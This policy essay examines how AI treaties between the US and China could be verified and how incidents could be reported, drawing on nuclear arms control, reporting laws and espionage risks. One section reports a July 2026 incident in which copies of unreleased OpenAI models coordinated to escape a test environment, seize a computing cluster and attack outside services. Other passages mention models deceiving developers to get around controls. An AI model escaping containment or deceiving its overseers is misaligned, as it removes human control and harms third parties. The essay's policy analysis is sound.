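*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes the most detailed case that AI agreements could be verified. Baker did the study mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. It covers agreements to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, to limit American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and to ban nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those governments have already managed.

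The argument covers only AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. Baker proposes building verification features into the chips, such as a log of their activity that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Inspectors would confirm that the chips have these features and then use them to check a developer's declarations.

Engineers would first need to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without revealing the developer's secrets. Governments would also need to set up a limited verification system early, with powers they can extend later. Nuclear verification developed this way, starting with research reactors and later expanding to all the nuclear facilities a country declared.

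Nuclear inspections also show the danger of checking only what a government declares. Until the 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, concentrated on declared sites. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to those inspectors visited, and other governments discovered it only after defeating Iraq in 1991. They then strengthened the agency's powers to look for undeclared sites. Inspectors who checked only announced training runs could similarly miss secret ones.

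The stronger nuclear systems have a good record, but it offers limited reassurance because few governments have tested them. Baker found only one known case, Iran, of a country pursuing a nuclear weapons programme under the IAEA's strengthened rules. Inspectors discovered undeclared activities there, but Iran's limited cooperation kept them from learning the details. Baker wrote in early 2023, before models like R1 showed how much developers could gain from further training and longer answers, though the study says governments should ideally update any threshold as training methods improve.

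Baker's argument also depends on access to the hardware, so it doesn't suggest that a rival could check a training notice from a distance. Research on the first preparation has advanced since then, and Baker and two other researchers developed the power-meter method, which still has to work outside a simulation. Seismologists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. Daley thinks AI is changing too fast to allow that much time, and recommends short rounds of joint testing that governments, companies and scientists could start before they agree on a treaty.

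## Can governments vouch for private companies, and will they accept being watched?

When the Soviet Union announced a missile test, the officers who sent the notice and the crew who fired the missile worked for the same government. The US government doesn't command frontier AI companies in this way, and even in China most developers are private firms. A government that wants to announce a training run must learn of it from the company and trust the company's account of its size and purpose, while the rival government must trust both the company and the government making the announcement.

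Governments have vouched for private industry before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, each member declares the private plants that make or use certain chemicals, and international inspectors can visit them. Members must also pass laws requiring companies to report. Congress passed its law only in October 1998, and the United States submitted its industrial declarations in 2000, about three years late, because the government had no power to demand the figures from companies until the law and its regulations were ready.

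### What companies have to report

The duties on AI companies are patchy, and none of them was written to supply notices to a rival.

| Where | What companies must report | What they need not report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, federal | No general duty for frontier models | Training runs and most incidents |
| California | Safety plans, critical safety incidents, summaries of risks from internal use | When, where and on how many chips a run takes place |
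| European Union | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and serious incidents | Models kept off the European market, and purely military systems |
| China | Services offered to the public that could influence opinion | Training runs, and models used only inside a company |

The U.S. government used to know more about private AI development, because an executive order of 2023 required companies to report major training runs. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposed that the two countries notify each other of such runs in the same way. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in 2026 IFP, a Washington think tank, was still urging Congress to pass a law on incident reporting. Some developers let federal experts test their models, but only voluntarily, which is a weak basis for a promise to another country.

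California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later training. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or warn the authorities within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The office may pass the report to the federal government but doesn't have to. A similar New York law, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. Neither law requires a company to announce a training run.

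The European Union's AI Act comes closest to doing so. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training crossing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines ask developers to estimate the total before a large run begins, so the Commission can receive notice while the model is still in training. An American company that plans to sell a model in Europe may therefore have to tell the Commission about a run that it need not report to the US government.

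China's main rules on generative AI date from August 2023. A company whose public service could sway opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The rules exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. Separate rules require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, some within an hour. According to AI Frontiers, leading Chinese companies have close ties to the state and must assist it at any time. The government can therefore probably learn much more by asking, though other governments can't tell how often it does.

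In all these places, regulators depend largely on what companies tell them. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, which is little compared with the cost of a frontier training run, though European fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A company that understated a training run could therefore cause its government to send a false notice in good faith. During the Cold War, a false launch notice would have meant that the government had lied or made a mistake, but a rival that received a false AI notice could not easily tell whether the government had done either or had been misinformed by a company.

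### An incident at OpenAI

An incident in July 2026 shows how many people have to act before a warning leaves the country. According to IFP, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a closed test environment. They took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) puts the number of agents at 700.

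Even if Washington had already promised to warn Beijing of such incidents, OpenAI would have had to notice the breakout, recognise that it was serious, and decide whether the law required a report. The California act covers a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could have argued for days over whether this breakout qualified. If OpenAI had filed a report, a state office would have had to forward it, and somebody in Washington would have had to decide to tell Beijing.

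The losses at each step compound. If a company recognises 90 per cent of serious incidents and reports 80 per cent of those, and the government passes on half of what it hears, the rival is warned of only 36 per cent of serious incidents. These figures are invented, but they show why a rival could conclude little from a year with few or no warnings, even if nobody had lied. A clear legal definition and a direct line from companies to the federal government would help with the middle steps, but not with the last, which is a political choice.

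### What a government gives up

Under SALT I, each superpower gave up little by agreeing not to interfere with the other's satellites, which would have flown overhead anyway. But learning what a data centre computes takes either spying or the owner's help, such as permission to install a power meter. A government that refuses the meter benefits by keeping the inside of its data centres secret from everyone except spies.

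The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this kind of problem explains why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises their argument, a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can expose the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. If no level of access reassures one side without endangering the other, the two governments won't sign an agreement, even if both intend to comply.

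The fear has some basis in history. During the 1990s, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for forbidden weapons. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that U.S. intelligence had used the inspectors' access to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. A few weeks earlier, American and British aircraft had bombed Iraq, including sites belonging to those services. Iraq had deceived the inspectors for years, but any government considering inspections could see that they might also help other countries spy on it or choose targets to bomb.

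Daley writes that to confirm a run stayed below a threshold, an inspector might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers would also show how quickly the country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. They might show which sites do work for the armed forces or intelligence agencies, and how a leading company organises its most valuable process.

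### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley agrees that a clever enough program could detect cheating from very little data, which is why optimists hope better analysis will ease this problem. But Daley argues that the same program would also extract more collateral information from that data. A series of simple reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Someone who combined these reports with satellite images, job advertisements and published research might work out when the next model was due. The owner also has to consider what a rival could learn from the stored data in five years, with much better software.

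A made-up example shows how this could prevent a deal. Suppose a power meter needs 120 readings a minute to recognise training, as in the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, and the owner of a site is willing to provide up to 200. The two sides can then agree on any number in between. Now suppose better software needs only 60 readings a minute, but the owner realises it would also reveal more about the company's work and so will provide no more than 40. A deal is now impossible. If the owner's limit had fallen only to 100, a deal would still have been possible, with less intrusion than before.

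The outcome depends on which limit falls faster, which Daley doesn't measure. The argument therefore doesn't establish that progress in monitoring will be self-defeating, but it is a reason to test what monitoring systems leak as well as what they catch.

Daley adds domestic politics to the problem. An owner who fears spying provides less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of an agreement can then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Something like this happened with nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept, not a scientist's calculation. The treaty signed that summer left out underground tests.

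In the same debate, opponents of a ban stressed that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which was possible but hard to do. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, expects similar arguments over AI. Someone will always be able to describe a way to split a run among small sites that the proposed monitors would miss. Even with engineers' estimates of how difficult this would be, only politicians can decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

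Daley proposes a remedy called filterability. A monitoring system should separate the information an agreement requires from everything else, and should let the inspected side verify what the system collected, kept and passed on. Its designers would have to state what it could reveal, test how much leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its answers with other data, and limit how long anyone keeps the records.

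With a power meter, this might mean a sealed device that analyses the readings on site, deletes them, and reports once a day whether it found the pattern of a training run. The owner would hold an identical device to take apart and test. American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on a similar idea for secret nuclear material from 1996 to 2002. Their instruments hid the measurements and showed only a red or green light, but no agreement put them into use.

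Even one answer a day would show the rival when the site was doing training runs. That matters less if the owner has already promised to announce large runs in advance. Trust in the device is a harder problem, because each side would worry that the other had hidden a way to extract more information or to make the device falsely report a quiet day. Daley cites work that reduced such leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but considers it unproven against a determined state. No device would stop intelligence agencies from learning things in other ways, and Daley hopes only to slow the cycle of suspicion.

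Governments have also changed their minds about access without any new device, as Moscow did at Stockholm in 1986, mainly because its leadership had changed. So the present reluctance need not be permanent. But both governments would have to see some benefit in being warned. Daley thinks this is most likely if neither expects a small lead in AI to last. A country that thought its lead would bring lasting dominance would have little reason to tell a weaker rival how far ahead it was.

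### Watching a laboratory or robbing it

Governments can spy on a rival's AI laboratories without its consent, but their spies may collect more than a measure of its progress. Jason Ross Arnold, who wrote the 2025 AI Frontiers article on deterrence by sabotage, warns that spying to follow a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing secrets to get ahead. An American analyst could count the silos in a picture of a Soviet missile field but couldn't use it to build a missile, whereas a spy who copies a laboratory's training code to find out how advanced it is also takes the means of catching up. The laboratory's government can't know whether the spy meant to monitor progress or steal secrets, and will probably assume theft.

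Relations between the two countries make that assumption likely. On 8 September 2026, according to Lim and Kok, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their answers, and thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. This method of copying, called distillation, requires only a customer's access to the model. If the American government already suspects Chinese customers of theft, it is unlikely to welcome Chinese monitors with access to the hardware.

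The two countries also differ in how much they reveal without meaning to. Arnold thinks China can learn about American AI work more easily than the United States can learn about China's. American companies have been careless about security, and an open society gives foreign spies more opportunities, while Chinese counterintelligence works under few legal restraints. American analysts have one advantage, because Chinese companies often release their models for anyone to download and examine. But analysts can test these models only after the developer has finished them, so the releases give no advance warning.

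This difference weakens reciprocity. Beijing can already learn a good deal from American permits, company accounts and news reports about where American companies build and what they plan. In an exchange of formal notices, China would therefore give up more secrecy than the United States and learn less, much as the Soviet Union did when it accepted observers at its exercises.

China may have another reason to keep quiet, because American rules limit which chips it can buy. After the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Commerce Department had just tightened the rules again, including those on Chinese customers who rent chips abroad. If an honest notice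 named newer American chips, the United States could use it as evidence to enforce those rules. The Soviet Union had a similar difficulty with its declarations on biological research. A notice could omit the chip type, but the rival would then find it harder to judge whether the site was large enough for the announced run.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have so far agreed on something much less demanding. On 20 September 2026, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He didn't explain how the notifications would work. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of that month's trade talks. It was the first held within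 trade talks, but American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024.

President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and both governments announced the results on 26 September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two commitments. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House expected the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese government expected it in November.

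Neither government defined an incident or set a deadline for reporting one, though the 1988 launch agreement had settled the equivalent points in about two pages. The Chinese side seems to have noticed the gap. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account belonging to China's state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026) that people close to the Chinese negotiators blamed the gap on a lack of time in September. It argued that the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what details, and what should happen if one side fails to report.

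It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 11 November Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported Bessent as saying in a speech that the United States had begun work on a new round of talks and that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. On 24 November Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still described the session as due that month.

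The leaders did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. In 2024 the two countries had made a similar commitment about decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country could check from outside whether the other was keeping the new promise. A satellite can photograph a missile launch, but it can't show whether an officer considered the computer's recommendation or just approved it.

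Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, observes that the dialogue and the channel include no means of enforcement or verification. They don't slow either country's AI development or change the balance between them. Lonergan therefore thinks it makes more sense to judge them as confidence-building measures than as arms control. That seems right, but most of the Cold War measures gave the receiver details to check against events. So far, the two countries have only agreed to have a channel for messages about AI, much like having the risk reduction centres without the agreements that set out what to send through them.

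Even a good channel is useless if nobody answers. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts, Lim and Kok recall. Ruhl notes that Beijing also ignored crisis lines in 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. In 2020, though, the senior American military officer, General Mark Milley, reportedly used a direct line to assure worried Chinese commanders that no attack was coming. The September summit may help, since the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But the AI dialogue grew out of trade talks led by the Treasury, and the public statements don't explain how it would work with the military channel if an incident looked like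 an attack.

### Does a warning need checking?

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two countries don't need to trust each other before setting up an incident channel, only to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities. There is good reason to think so, because a warning leads the receiver to take more care, whereas an advance notice reassures it that an alarming event will have an innocent explanation. If Beijing believed a false American warning about a runaway model, its engineers might waste a night checking their networks. If it believed a false assurance that a training run was harmless, it might lose months in which it could have responded.

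The receiver can also test many warnings by acting on them. Suppose Washington tells Beijing that an American model has escaped and is breaking into servers, and sends a list of the addresses the model is using. Chinese engineers can look for those addresses in their own records and block them. The evidence is already on their machines, so they don't need a satellite or an inspector.

But an incident warning usually carries an assurance as well. Washington would want Beijing to believe that the model had acted without orders, and the server records wouldn't show that. A government could launch a cyberattack and blame a runaway model, so the receiver would have to look at what the sender did next. A government that shut the model down, shared technical details and helped repair the damage would be easier to believe than one that only sent a message. An early warning would also help, because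 an attacker would have little reason to reveal an operation before anyone had noticed it.

Missing warnings are the larger problem. The Soviet Union didn't tell its neighbours about the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986. It admitted the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish plant had detected the fallout. That September, governments adopted a convention requiring prompt notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. This duty is fairly easy to enforce because fallout crosses borders and any country with a detector can find it.

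Some AI incidents would spread in a similar way. A model that attacked servers abroad would leave records there, although the victims might not know who had built it. But if a model deceived its developers inside a closed laboratory, or if someone stole a model's files, there would be nothing for a foreign government to find. Companies and governments have strong reasons to hide such incidents, which are embarrassing and may reveal how capable an unreleased model is. To learn of them, a rival government would depend on leaks and on employees willing to speak, unless the developer's own government had better ways of finding out and shared what it learned.
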